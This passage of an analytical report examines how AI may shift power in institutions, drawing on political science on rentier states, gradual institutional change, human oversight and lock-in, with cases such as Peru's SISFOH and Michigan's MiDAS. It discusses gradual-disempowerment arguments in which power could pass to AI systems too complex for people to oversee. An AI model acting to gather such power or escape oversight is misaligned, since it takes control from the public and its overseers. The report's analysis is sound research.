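But being needed doesn't always give people power. Tilly also described states, notably Russia, that took what they needed by force. Russian rulers needed peasants to farm and fight, but serfdom tied the peasants to the land, so most had little chance to leave or bargain. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Agustina Paglayan (2022) to support the claim that states provided public education because they depended on their citizens. Paglayan herself argues that states expanded schooling to teach obedience after internal violence.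 That fits the idea that states need people's cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that this need makes them serve people's interests.

Their other main comparison is with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. According to Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani (1987), whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, such states can become more independent of their citizens. People who pay no taxes engage less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit suggests that states relying on AI to run the economy and the military could also become more independent of their citizens.

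*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and rentier theory doesn't predict such poverty. A rentier state can be generous to its citizens, and the worry is that they have little say over whether it stays that way.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Because these countries also differ in many other ways, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil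 began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments captured revenue that foreign companies had previously kept. This timing fits the theory, which requires the state itself to receive the money, but Andersen and Ross proposed it after seeing Haber and Menaldo's results.

Even if Andersen and Ross are right, something that keeps a country from becoming a democracy may not be enough to destroy an established one. Norway was democratic long before it found oil and has remained so, and many countries were likewise democracies before they adopted AI. But the comparison could also understate the danger, because oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, some of whom AI might replace. It seems reasonable to treat the oil states as a warning, but not as a basis for estimating how likely democracies are to fail.

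### Votes and property without work

People can have political influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability for AI agents, says more generally that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If those powers are enough, an agency that replaces all its caseworkers with AI will still answer to the public.

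*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moves elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues describe how politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until they are approving proposals they can't assess. Pensioners' influence also depends partly on other people's work, because a government that ignored an election would need officials and soldiers to go along with it.

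The policy-myopia paper goes further, describing a chain of events that ends in irreversible disempowerment. Human deliberation comes to look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI, people lose the capacity to judge for themselves, and then they can no longer challenge the result. Each step could happen, but the conclusion depends on all of them, and the evidence on whether experienced professionals lose skills is still mixed. An assessor can test the end of the chain directly by checking whether an agency's decisions change within a year or two of a new government promising to treat disabled claimants more generously. If the budget and the law allow the change but it doesn't happen, votes have probably lost some of their effect on that agency.

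Some checks on the state work because it needs people to fill a particular role. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists jury nullification alongside voting and protest. Jurors nullify a law when they acquit someone they believe has broken it, and they can do so because the court can't convict without them. Staff who must complete a step in every case are in a similar position, although a court can't replace jurors with a few managers.

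Property could also protect people who no longer work, since those who own shares in AI companies may grow richer as wages fall. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge (2025), who points out that the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners may not keep their power if other people's wealth grows much faster than theirs. If a family's savings grow by 3% a year in an economy that grows by 10%, after about ten and a half years the savings are 37% larger but half as large relative to the economy.

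But the aristocrats declined slowly, and many stayed rich for generations. If a family owned a share of the whole economy's assets, its wealth could grow as fast as the economy for as long as the law protected its property. The objection therefore applies well to people with substantial investments, but it hardly applies to the many people who live mainly on their wages.

### Owners and officials

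In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine also compare AI with oil, but emphasise who controls AI. They argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have less reason to invest in ordinary people. On this view, most people lose power because those who control AI gain it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) raises a similar concern that the few companies that supply advanced AI may have different interests from everyone else.

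Kulveit and colleagues accept that power could become concentrated in this way, but they think much of it could also pass to AI systems themselves, because the work would be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. The two possibilities need different remedies. If a minister or a company has gained power, voters, courts or competition regulators can try to take it back. Replacing the minister wouldn't help much if she had only been approving what an AI system proposed.

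In a particular agency, it is often possible to find out which has happened. Suppose its AI system refuses every claim that scores below 60 points:

- If the minister can raise the threshold to 70 tomorrow and no caseworker can object, power has moved from the caseworkers to the minister. Kulveit and colleagues give this kind of control as one reason for governments to adopt AI, since a system that stays under their control doesn't challenge them on grounds of conscience.
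- If only the supplier's engineers can change the threshold, and the contract lets them refuse, some of the power has moved to the supplier.
- If the minister can change it but always asks another AI system for a number and accepts the answer, her control may exist only on paper. The assessor would need to know whether she has ever rejected a number, and whether she could explain why.

States could also become more dependent on AI companies as they become less dependent on citizens. If five AI companies each paid 12% of a government's revenue, any one of them could cause a crisis by moving abroad. A single worker who stops paying tax doesn't have that effect, so workers have to act together to exert the same pressure.

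### Organised resistance

Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Emerson's theory supports this objection, since he uses organised labour as an example of weaker parties joining together to reduce an imbalance. Jedlička points to strikes and bargaining over AI in the creative industries. The Writers Guild of America, for instance, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won a rule that studios can't require writers to use it. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation.

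He doesn't assume that the resisters would win. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI might form a bloc to defend it, which could lead to a long political conflict. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ. This makes a single global loss of influence less likely, although Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that limit AI would fall behind those that don't.

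The writers' strike put pressure on the studios because they still needed writers. A union that waits until AI can do most of its members' work will have much less to bargain with. The best time to negotiate a rule that a human must do part of the work is therefore while the employer would still struggle without the staff, and slow adoption would extend that period. But the loss of leverage is also hardest to see then, so members may not think the issue is worth a strike.

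### AI delegates and deliberation tools

AI can also give people leverage they never had. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer might use it to read a forty-page decision, find a mistake and draft an appeal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would faithfully represent a person's interests and keep pace with the AI systems on the other side.

A delegate helps most when its user has another way to check its advice. If the company that built the agency's system also built the claimant's delegate, she depends on that company for both the decision and the challenge to it. Even a delegate from another company may miss the agency's mistake, because models from different companies make many of the same errors. Appeals that are easy to file can also overwhelm a tribunal, as easily produced grant applications overwhelmed the NIH. An assessor should therefore measure how many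 wrong decisions claimants overturn and how long that takes, rather than how many appeals they file.

Other tools help groups agree on what they want. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained an AI system to draft statements that a group could accept. Participants gave their opinions, criticised the drafts and received a revised version. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. This is good evidence that AI can help people find common ground, but it doesn't show that they gained power, because no government had to act on the statements.

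*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI tools in public deliberation but warns that people may let AI form their opinions for them, or that whoever runs the tool may use it to persuade them. Agreement is worth less if the participants haven't done the reasoning themselves. The paper recommends that people check what the AI writes, see several options instead of one, and be free to take part without AI. It also suggests deliberately making the process less convenient so that people have to engage with the issue.

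A city council could test whether AI deliberation tools give residents more power by choosing at random which neighbourhood assemblies get one and promising every assembly a public vote on its main proposal. If the assemblies with the tool get more of their proposals adopted, and members still support those proposals after a few weeks without it, the tool has probably increased their influence. If the council rejects nearly everything from both groups, the residents may have reached better agreements without gaining any power over the council.

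## Identifying the kind of institutional change

Suppose the benefits office's AI system refuses claims that score below 60, and the minister raises that threshold to 70. Thousands more people lose their claims, yet the benefits law stays the same. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen (2005), in the *Introduction* to a collection of studies of rich economies, complained that other scholars were missing changes of this kind and tended to understate how much had changed or to treat every change as a small adjustment that kept the old system going.

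### Five types of change

Streeck and Thelen distinguished five types of gradual change: displacement, layering, drift, conversion and exhaustion. A hypothetical law can illustrate all five. It requires unemployed people to apply for twelve jobs a month and review the applications with a caseworker, who suggests improvements.

In displacement, new rules replace old ones. Parliament might repeal the twelve-application rule and have an AI system score each claimant's efforts instead. Displacement can also happen slowly. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a summary of the five types, gives the example of the 1980s, when previously minor liberal market arrangements became dominant. Likewise, the office might offer the AI score to a few claimants as an alternative and find ten years later that nobody uses the old procedure.

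In layering, new rules are added alongside the old ones and change how the institution as a whole works. The office might keep the applications and the meetings but require an AI system to grade every application first. Claimants would then start writing for the grader, and caseworkers would spend the meetings explaining grades. Academic journals and conferences are layering when they add rules about AI to their existing rules on refereeing.

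In drift, a rule stays the same while circumstances change, so its effects change. If AI can write twelve job applications in ten minutes, meeting a requirement to apply for jobs no longer shows that someone is looking for work. Jacob Hacker developed the idea in his research on US social policy. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) uses the example of the federal minimum wage, which doesn't rise with prices unless Congress passes a new law. Between 2009 and 2025 it stayed at $7.25 an hour while prices rose by about half, so it bought about a third less. Blocking an increase had a similar effect to repealing the minimum wage, so opponents didn't need to repeal it. Hacker and colleagues reserve the term for rules that somebody deliberately holds in place. With AI, it is also worth looking for rules that have lost their effect because nobody noticed that circumstances had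 changed.

In conversion, a rule stays the same but somebody turns it to a new purpose. The United States passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade". As Hacker and colleagues recount, corporations then persuaded federal courts that the phrase also covered union organising. The benefits office collected its record of applications to give advice. It would be converting its rule if it began using that record to stop the payments of anyone who was a day late.

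Exhaustion means that an institution uses up something it needs to work. If 50,000 claimants each send twelve applications a month, employers receive 600,000. Some employers might stop advertising through the job centre, eventually leaving claimants with too few vacancies to apply for. The scheme would break down even though every claimant and caseworker had followed the rules. Caseworkers who stop writing notes can exhaust the office's shared file in the same way.

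The classification applies to a particular rule, so one institution can show several types of change at once. Drift and conversion are the easiest to confuse, because both leave the rule's wording unchanged. To tell them apart, the assessor has to find out whether somebody decided to use the rule differently.

### Veto power and discretion

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen (2010) predict the likely type of change from two facts: whether supporters of the existing rules can veto a change, and how much discretion the rules leave to those who interpret or enforce them.

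| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the rules have a strong veto | Layering | Drift |
| Supporters of the rules have a weak veto | Displacement | Conversion |

If parliament is too divided to repeal the twelve-application rule, and the rule is too precise to reinterpret, reformers can only add something alongside it. If the rule is vague, the same deadlock tends to produce drift, because officials can neglect to adapt it as circumstances change. When the veto is weak, reformers can replace a precise rule. They may not need to replace a vague one, because they can use it for a different purpose. The grid covers these four outcomes but not exhaustion.

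*Gradual institutional change* (2013) quotes Mahoney and Thelen's argument that incremental change emerges in the "gaps" or "soft spots" between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. AI systems often operate in these gaps and can affect both sides of the grid.

AI can weaken an informal veto, such as caseworkers' ability to refuse an instruction they think unlawful. It can also help a minister avoid a formal one. Parliament might reject a bill that cut support for disabled claimants, but a minister could make the same cut without a vote by changing a threshold in a computer system.

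AI can also create a veto. If a new law would require the office to rebuild a system that six other programmes rely on, the supplier's estimate that the work would take two years and £40 million may stop the law as effectively as a vote against it.

Giovanni Capoccia, a political scientist, cautions that theories of gradual change can underestimate the power of the people already in charge. Those people often control when a reform comes up for decision, so they can steer, delay or prevent it. It therefore seems best to classify a change from the evidence first and then use the grid as a check. A mismatch between the evidence and the grid can be informative. For example, if the assessor finds conversion in a country where the opposition can block almost any law, somebody may have found a way around parliament, such as changing a software setting.

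### Discretion moves to the designers

The grid's other axis, discretion, is harder to measure once an institution uses AI, because the people who have it may no longer deal directly with the public. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and caseworkers in effect make policy. They have too many cases and their rules are often vague or contradictory, so their habits and shortcuts determine what people actually get.

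Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002) described how computers had changed officials' discretion in the Netherlands, using student grants and traffic fines as examples. Officials had once decided each case themselves, but then began using screens that structured their decisions. Later, computers handled most cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff mainly dealt with questions and complaints. Discretion passed to the people who designed the systems, including the lawyers and programmers who turned legislation into code.

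In a footnote to *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make a similar point about AI, which they credit to the legal scholar Ari Waldman. They argue that AI moves decisions back to the design stage, and from people with expertise in a field such as healthcare to people with expertise in coding.

The designers' choices also affect many more people. A caseworker who reads the law strictly affects the 20 people whose claims she decides that day, while a designer who sets the threshold at 65 instead of 60 affects all 800 whose claims the office decides a day. If 4% of claims score between the two figures, he refuses another 32 people a day, or 8,000 in a year of 250 working days, without seeing any of their files.

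In the systems that Bovens and Zouridis studied, someone could find the rule by reading the code. A model trained on past decisions can apply distinctions that nobody wrote down. Its designers choose the data and what the model should predict, but they may not know how it will treat a particular kind of claim. If caseworkers consult a general chatbot, some of the discretion may pass to the chatbot's engineers, who have never read the country's benefits law.

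To find out how much discretion caseworkers still exercise, the assessor can give several of them the same borderline claims. If two caseworkers disagreed about 30% of such claims before the AI system arrived and disagree about 3% now, they are exercising much less discretion, whatever the law allows. Better training could also explain the agreement, so the assessor should have some of them decide the claims without the system. The assessor can also check the system's change log to see who altered its settings and whether anyone outside the design team had to approve the changes.

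### When a person signs but doesn't decide

Many governments try to keep discretion with officials by requiring a person to oversee what an algorithm recommends. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require the human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safer than they are. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works.

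Newer evidence is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the participants had no backlog of real cases. A recent scandal over childcare benefits had probably also made Dutch officials warier of algorithms.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An officer who can no longer decide claims well herself is therefore unlikely to improve the system's decisions by checking them, which is one way individual dependence contributes to institutional change.

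Workload can matter as much as skill. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the requests, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors can't have read the patients' files before signing the rejections.

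A rule that requires a signature can drift. Suppose an officer must confirm every refusal and has 400 minutes a day to do so. With 50 refusals a day, she has eight minutes for each. If an AI system lets the office process many more claims and she receives 400 refusals a day, she has one minute for each. The rule still requires her to confirm every refusal, but a claimant may notice little difference from Michigan, where a fraud-detection system often accused unemployed people without any human review.

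The officer's override rate doesn't show whether she is still deciding. If she reverses 0.2% of the system's refusals, she may be inattentive or the system may be very good. To find out which, the office could have a colleague decide a random sample of the claims whose refusal she confirmed, without seeing the system's recommendation. If 6% of those refusals turn out to be wrong, she is catching only about 3% of the wrong refusals that reach her, even if all her reversals are right.

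### Peru's emergency payments

Gualdi and Ong (2025), in *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, apply two of the five types to a real case. Peru's government used a household targeting system called SISFOH to class people as "not poor", "poor" or "very poor", based on information such as salary, electricity use, private health insurance and whether the household owned a vehicle. Gualdi and Ong call it an AI system, though the criteria they list would also fit a fairly simple scoring formula. Over the years, more and more ministries and agencies began using it to decide who could receive their benefits.

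When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Peru's government designed and delivered a one-off subsidy of 380 soles (about $110) per household in less than two weeks. The subsidy was meant for people who couldn't work because of the lockdown, and the government used SISFOH to identify poor and very poor households in urban areas. Some people received money they weren't entitled to, and others in need got nothing. Gualdi and Ong cite Peru's comptroller general, who found that misallocations concerned nearly 10% of recipients. It is unclear how that figure counts households that wrongly got nothing, since they weren't recipients.

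Gualdi and Ong interviewed three former ministers, a former deputy minister and two senior civil servants. They classify the first payment as drift, because the poverty categories stayed the same while the pandemic changed who needed help. People whom SISFOH listed as not poor could lose their whole income and still not qualify. Officials resisted changing the system because they were used to it and because so much of the welfare state relied on it.

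They class what happened next as conversion. The government had built SISFOH to identify the poor and exclude everyone else, but now used its data to find people who needed help even though they weren't poor. It paid further subsidies until coverage was almost universal, an approach a former minister called "reverse targeting".

Drift reasonably describes the poverty categories, but not the subsidy, which was new. The evidence that AI caused the resistance is weaker. A civil servant told Gualdi and Ong that staff had expertise in SISFOH, but staff could be just as attached to a paper register.

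Conversion is more doubtful. The government did put SISFOH's data to a new use, but it also created additional subsidies for groups such as self-employed workers and rural households, and adding new measures beside an old one is layering. According to one former minister, officials found informal workers by taking the national identity register and removing everyone who still had a formal job, which doesn't obviously involve SISFOH. The government seems to have converted a database and layered new payments onto its welfare policy.

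Mahoney and Thelen's grid predicts layering when there is a strong veto and officials have little discretion. SISFOH's fixed categories left officials little discretion, so the grid also predicts layering here if the difficulty of rebuilding SISFOH counts as a strong veto. Gualdi and Ong's framework covers only drift and conversion, which may be why layering doesn't come up.

Six interviews can show how senior people understood their own decisions, but not how front-line staff used the system or whether a different system would have made reform easier. They took place in late 2022, more than two years after the first payment, so some of what the policymakers described as strategy may have been improvisation at the time.

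The case doesn't show individual dependence adding up to institutional change either, because the government chose SISFOH and applied it to everyone, much as a hospital board might buy a system to sort emergency patients. Officials' reliance on SISFOH may have made it harder to replace, but they came to rely on it because the government had chosen it.

### Does AI degrade institutions by design?

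Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, make a much broader claim than Gualdi and Ong. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, the free press and democracy itself. They argue that AI damages these institutions in three ways, even when people use it as its designers intended.

The first is that AI undermines expertise. When one employee takes over from another, she learns the job and adapts it to new circumstances. Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution loses this learning and adaptation when AI does the work. AI is also trained on past data, so it performs badly when the world changes.

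AI also removes the points in a decision at which people would stop to think or object. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov as someone who did object. In 1983, the Soviet officer disobeyed orders and didn't report an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a system error. In a court, the losing side might get no reasons it could challenge. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who imposes an unusually long sentence and explains only that her AI system calculates the best one.

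Finally, AI isolates people from one another. Colleagues who consult a chatbot instead of each other have fewer chances to argue, build trust and develop a shared purpose. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey on "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. About half of recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative, capable and reliable.

Each of these things can happen, but the evidence falls well short of showing that AI is a death sentence for institutions. The paper's tax and sentencing cases are hypothetical, and the survey measured people's opinions of their colleagues. The main real example is the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative that began in January 2025. Hartzog and Silbey say that it ignored human experts and cut the jobs of people who could have resisted questionable decisions. If so, officials chose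 to remove those people. This looks more like displacement by those in power than damage that AI does by design, so the example supports a claim about misuse, which Hartzog and Silbey say they aren't making.

The argument about expertise is also hard to test as stated, because any answer from AI would harm the institution, either by making staff less skilled if it is right or by leaving damage to repair if it is wrong. Whether staff lose skills can be tested, though, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear decline among experienced doctors after they stopped using AI.

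The best reply comes from Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School. In an abstract that *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, he asks what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with. They seem to compare it with institutions as they ought to work rather than with courts and universities as they are. For somebody facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer, the right comparison is between an AI system's imperfect advice and no advice at all.

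Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers in 2026 for Jotwell, a website where law professors write about recent scholarship. He points out that Suffolk is embracing AI enthusiastically and that Perlman used Claude to help draft the reply. Neither fact weakens the question, but Horwitz thinks it is somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey's paper is valuable for its attention to the norms and relationships that hold an institution together, and not just to what the institution produces.

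Horwitz himself objects that the decline began before AI. He cites a 2020 dispute at the *New York Times*, in which the publisher gave in to a staff revolt against the opinion editor. He sees this as a sign that people had already stopped respecting institutional roles. On this view, AI speeds up a process that has other causes. A dispute at one newspaper is weak evidence for such a general decline, but Horwitz is right that an assessor needs to know how an institution was changing before its members used AI.

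It also matters which systems the claim covers. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but hopes its title will specify "generative" AI, because he reads it as a critique of current approaches. Hartzog and Silbey define their subject more broadly, to include facial recognition and automated content moderation. Findings about chatbots may not apply to a scoring system like SISFOH, and vice versa.

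Of the five types, Hartzog and Silbey mostly describe drift followed by exhaustion. People stop adapting the rules, and the institution then runs out of the expertise and trust it needs. An assessor can look for both in a single court by checking whether judges still revise their procedures when circumstances change, and whether new judges still learn to write reasons without AI. Horwitz suggests that Perlman weighs harms against benefits, whereas Hartzog and Silbey treat the threat as so catastrophic and irreversible that it calls for precaution. How much caution is justified therefore depends partly on whether an institution can recover.

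The table gives a sign of each type that an assessor can observe, and the mistake that is easiest to make.

| Type | Observable sign | Common misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The old rule disappears or falls out of use, and a new one governs the same cases | A software upgrade, if the assessor looks only at the technology |
| Layering | The old rule remains in force, but a newer rule beside it determines more and more of the outcomes | Conversion, if officials also put old data to a new use, as in Peru |
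| Drift | The text and stated purpose stay the same, but outcomes change as circumstances do | Stability, because nobody has amended anything and officials still sign each decision |
| Conversion | The text stays the same, but a memo, ruling or software setting turns it to a new purpose | Drift, if the assessor doesn't find out who made the decision |
| Exhaustion | Routine operation reduces the supply of something the institution needs, such as trained recruits or written reasons | A temporary shortage, if the assessor doesn't ask what caused it |

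## Testing whether the change can be reversed

A new minister who thinks the benefits office refuses too many claims can lower its threshold from 70 back to 60 in an afternoon. If she wants caseworkers to decide claims themselves again, she may need two years, because many of them have never done it. Reversal cost is the time, money and political effort needed to undo a change, compared with what it took to make it. Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it would take more of these than those able to leave are willing to spend. A change that has lasted ten years may be locked in, or people may prefer it, and the assessor has to find out which.

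### How early steps make later ones more likely

In path dependence, earlier steps make further steps in the same direction more likely, because each raises the return to continuing. The economist Brian Arthur listed four sources of such increasing returns in technology, which Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies to institutions. All four could occur in a benefits office that uses AI:

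- Set-up costs: the office has already paid to install its system, so another thousand claims cost it little, whereas a different method would mean paying to set up again.
- Learning: caseworkers get better at using the system, and the supplier improves it as they do.
- Coordination: the system becomes more useful as tribunals and other agencies adopt the same file formats.
- Expectations: managers buy the system they expect to become standard, which helps to make it standard.

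AI dependence can strengthen the second of these. As the system becomes more valuable, the alternative also becomes less valuable if caseworkers get worse at deciding claims unaided.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used a simple model to show how chance can decide which option wins. Suppose benefits offices across a country choose permanently, one after another, between two methods. In one, a caseworker decides each claim and an AI system checks the decision. In the other, the AI decides and a caseworker checks. Half the offices prefer each method, and having its preferred method is worth £35,000 a year to an office. Each method is also worth an extra £10,000 a year to an office for every office already using it, because offices share training and guidance.

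At first every office follows its own preference. Once one method is four offices ahead, its lead is worth £40,000 to the next office, which outweighs any preference, so every later office chooses the leader. If the offices choose in random order, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one each time until then. The chance that the AI-first method wins when it is *x* offices ahead is

(*x* + 4)/8.

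AI-first has a 50% chance of winning at the start and a 75% chance once it is two offices ahead. It takes an average of 16 offices' choices for one method to win. If two offices that prefer AI-first happen to choose early, they can therefore make it the likely winner, even though the offices are evenly split.

An office that prefers caseworkers to decide first gives up more money by doing so as AI-first's lead grows. It gives up only £5,000 a year when AI-first is four offices ahead, so a small grant would change its choice, but £165,000 when AI-first is 20 offices ahead. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concluded that small taxes and subsidies stop working once a technology is locked in. He added that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

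The result depends on every new user continuing to add value. Arthur notes that two technologies can coexist if these gains level off, and the fiftieth office to adopt a method probably adds little to shared training. The model also assumes that an office can't switch methods after choosing one, so it explains how a method becomes dominant better than how hard it would be to abandon.

### Why politics is more prone to lock-in

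Pierson argues that politics offers fewer ways out of a bad arrangement than a market does, and has more sources of increasing returns. In a market, someone with a better product can sell it, and an employee with a bad boss can look for another job. In politics, people usually have to act together, so they back whatever they expect others to back. Laws bind even those who oppose them, and people build skills and careers around them. Those in authority can change the rules to increase their own power. Results are also hard to measure, so mistaken beliefs about what works can survive for a long time.

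Pierson gives three more reasons why a political change is hard to undo. Public institutions rarely face competitors that would replace them if they did badly, and they learn slowly from their mistakes. Politicians focus on the next election, but the drawbacks of switching usually come before it and the benefits after. The people who design political institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, to bind their successors or to make their own promises credible.

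Unlike markets, governments can make everyone switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric measurements, where the main obstacle was getting everyone to change together. A ministry could likewise order every benefits office to start letting caseworkers decide first on the same day, and the shared training and guidance would change with them. But an order can't restore a skill that caseworkers have lost. A change that persists because no office wants to move alone may therefore be much easier to reverse than one that persists because nobody can do the old job.

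### When persistence is not a mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that other economists have inferred too much from persistence. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separates three claims, using the victory of VHS video recorders over Betamax as an example. If the two formats were equally good, an early choice had lasting effects but did no harm. If Betamax turned out to be better but nobody could have known it, the choice was regrettable but reasonable. The market failed only if people could have known that Betamax was better and could have had it for less than it was worth. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of switching, so keeping an inferior method isn't a failure if replacing it would cost more than it gained.

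Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the standard examples of failure, including VHS and the QWERTY keyboard. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they find no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but say that less is known about other settings. Pierson's reply concerns those settings. An investor can profit from a better product, which gives markets a way out of bad choices, but nobody can patent a better court procedure and collect the gains. This is a good reason to expect more uncorrected mistakes in institutions. It doesn't show that any particular change was a mistake, so the assessor still has to identify an alternative that was better and attainable.

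The comparison has to include everyone affected. Suppose going back to the old procedure would cost a benefits office £600,000 and prevent wrong refusals that cost claimants £400,000 a year. The reversal would pay for itself in 18 months, but the office won't choose it if claimants bear all the losses. If parliament could make the office compensate them, a better arrangement is attainable and the office is locked in to a mistake. If the wrong refusals cost claimants only £20,000 a year, the reversal would take 30 years to pay for itself. Keeping the new procedure would then probably be right, even if most caseworkers disliked it.

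### Estimating the reversal cost

To estimate the cost for a particular institution, the assessor needs to find out four things:

- Who could reverse the change, and whose agreement they would need. A manager's memo, a new contract and an act of parliament require very different amounts of political effort.
- Whether skills, staff and records remain. Unannounced tests without the AI show who can still do the work. The office also needs its old guidance and case files in a form that staff can use.
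- Which contracts and statutes bind the institution. These include notice periods, exit fees, rights to the data and any other programmes that rely on the system.
- How long reversal took in comparable cases, counting from the decision to reverse until the institution was working properly again.

The £600,000 in the example might consist of £240,000 to retrain 24 caseworkers, £150,000 to end the supplier's contract early and £210,000 for temporary staff. If installing the system cost £300,000 and took four months, a reversal that takes 18 months would cost twice as much and take four and a half times as long. Waiting for the contract to expire would save £150,000 but could cost more if the remaining skilled caseworkers left in the meantime.

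### Six American welfare systems

The most direct evidence on reversal comes from *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), which examines whether six state and county systems mainly supported people or mainly controlled them, and how this changed. It describes each system at two or three points in its history, such as its launch or the aftermath of a court ruling, making 14 points in all. Dedyaev rated six features at each point: whether the system did what the agency said it was for, how well appeals worked, how far the law tied people's entitlements to the system, where human judgment came in, which results the agency publicised, and who bore the consequences of false alarms. This produced 84 ratings from 52 documents.

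| System | Purpose | Change that Dedyaev reports |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Detect fraud in unemployment benefits | Towards control, then a partial reversal |
| New York Department of Labor | Detect fraud in unemployment benefits | An emergency tool became permanent, and appeals got worse |
| HealthChoice Illinois | Assign people to health plans under Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes | The law tied entitlements more closely to the system |
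| Homelessness Prevention Unit, Los Angeles County | Find people at risk of homelessness | None towards control |
| Family Screening Tool, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Score risk in child welfare cases | None in either direction |
| Foster care programme, Washington State | Support young people leaving foster care | Two laws strengthened the support |

Dedyaev concludes that shifts towards control are routine, but reversals are rare and need a court, a new law or a scandal. The proposed reason is that agencies can count the money they save and the violations they catch more easily than the harm they prevent. New York's labour department, for example, publicised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" but couldn't document the figure when the State Comptroller audited it. The audit couldn't force a change, and a bill on the matter passed one house of the legislature but never got a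 vote in the other.

"Routine" is too strong for this evidence. Only three of the six systems moved towards control, and Dedyaev chose the cases to show different parts of the process, so they don't show how common it is. The claim that reversal is difficult rests on one case, in Michigan. Dedyaev rated the systems alone, though a published codebook lets others check the ratings. As Dedyaev acknowledges, the documents are fuller where a system caused a public conflict, so quiet changes may be missing, including both easy corrections and shifts towards control.

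### What it took to undo MiDAS

Michigan launched MiDAS in 2013. Without human involvement, it could label someone a fraudster and demand that they repay their unemployment benefits with a large penalty. According to Dedyaev, it falsely accused about 40,000 people. Michigan settled a lawsuit, *Zynda*, in 2017, and the legislature amended the law that year. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court recognised in *Bauserman* that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. A court approved a $20 million settlement in 2024, an average of about $500 for each person falsely accused.

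Dedyaev says the reversal took nine years, but the interventions ran for seven, from 2017 to 2024. The total is nine only if the count starts in 2015, when the automated accusations ended, according to the study's own timeline. If the accusations did end then, most of the nine years were spent changing the law and compensating people, not switching the system off.

The $20 million is also a poor measure of reversal cost. It compensates people for harm already done, so Michigan might have owed it even if restoring the old procedure had cost nothing. Dedyaev compares it with the single administrative decision that started the automated accusations, but this comparison leaves out what Michigan spent on building MiDAS. A fair comparison would set the cost of building MiDAS against the cost of replacing it and count compensation separately. Compensation still matters to an assessor because it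 shows how much harm can build up while an institution is slow to act.

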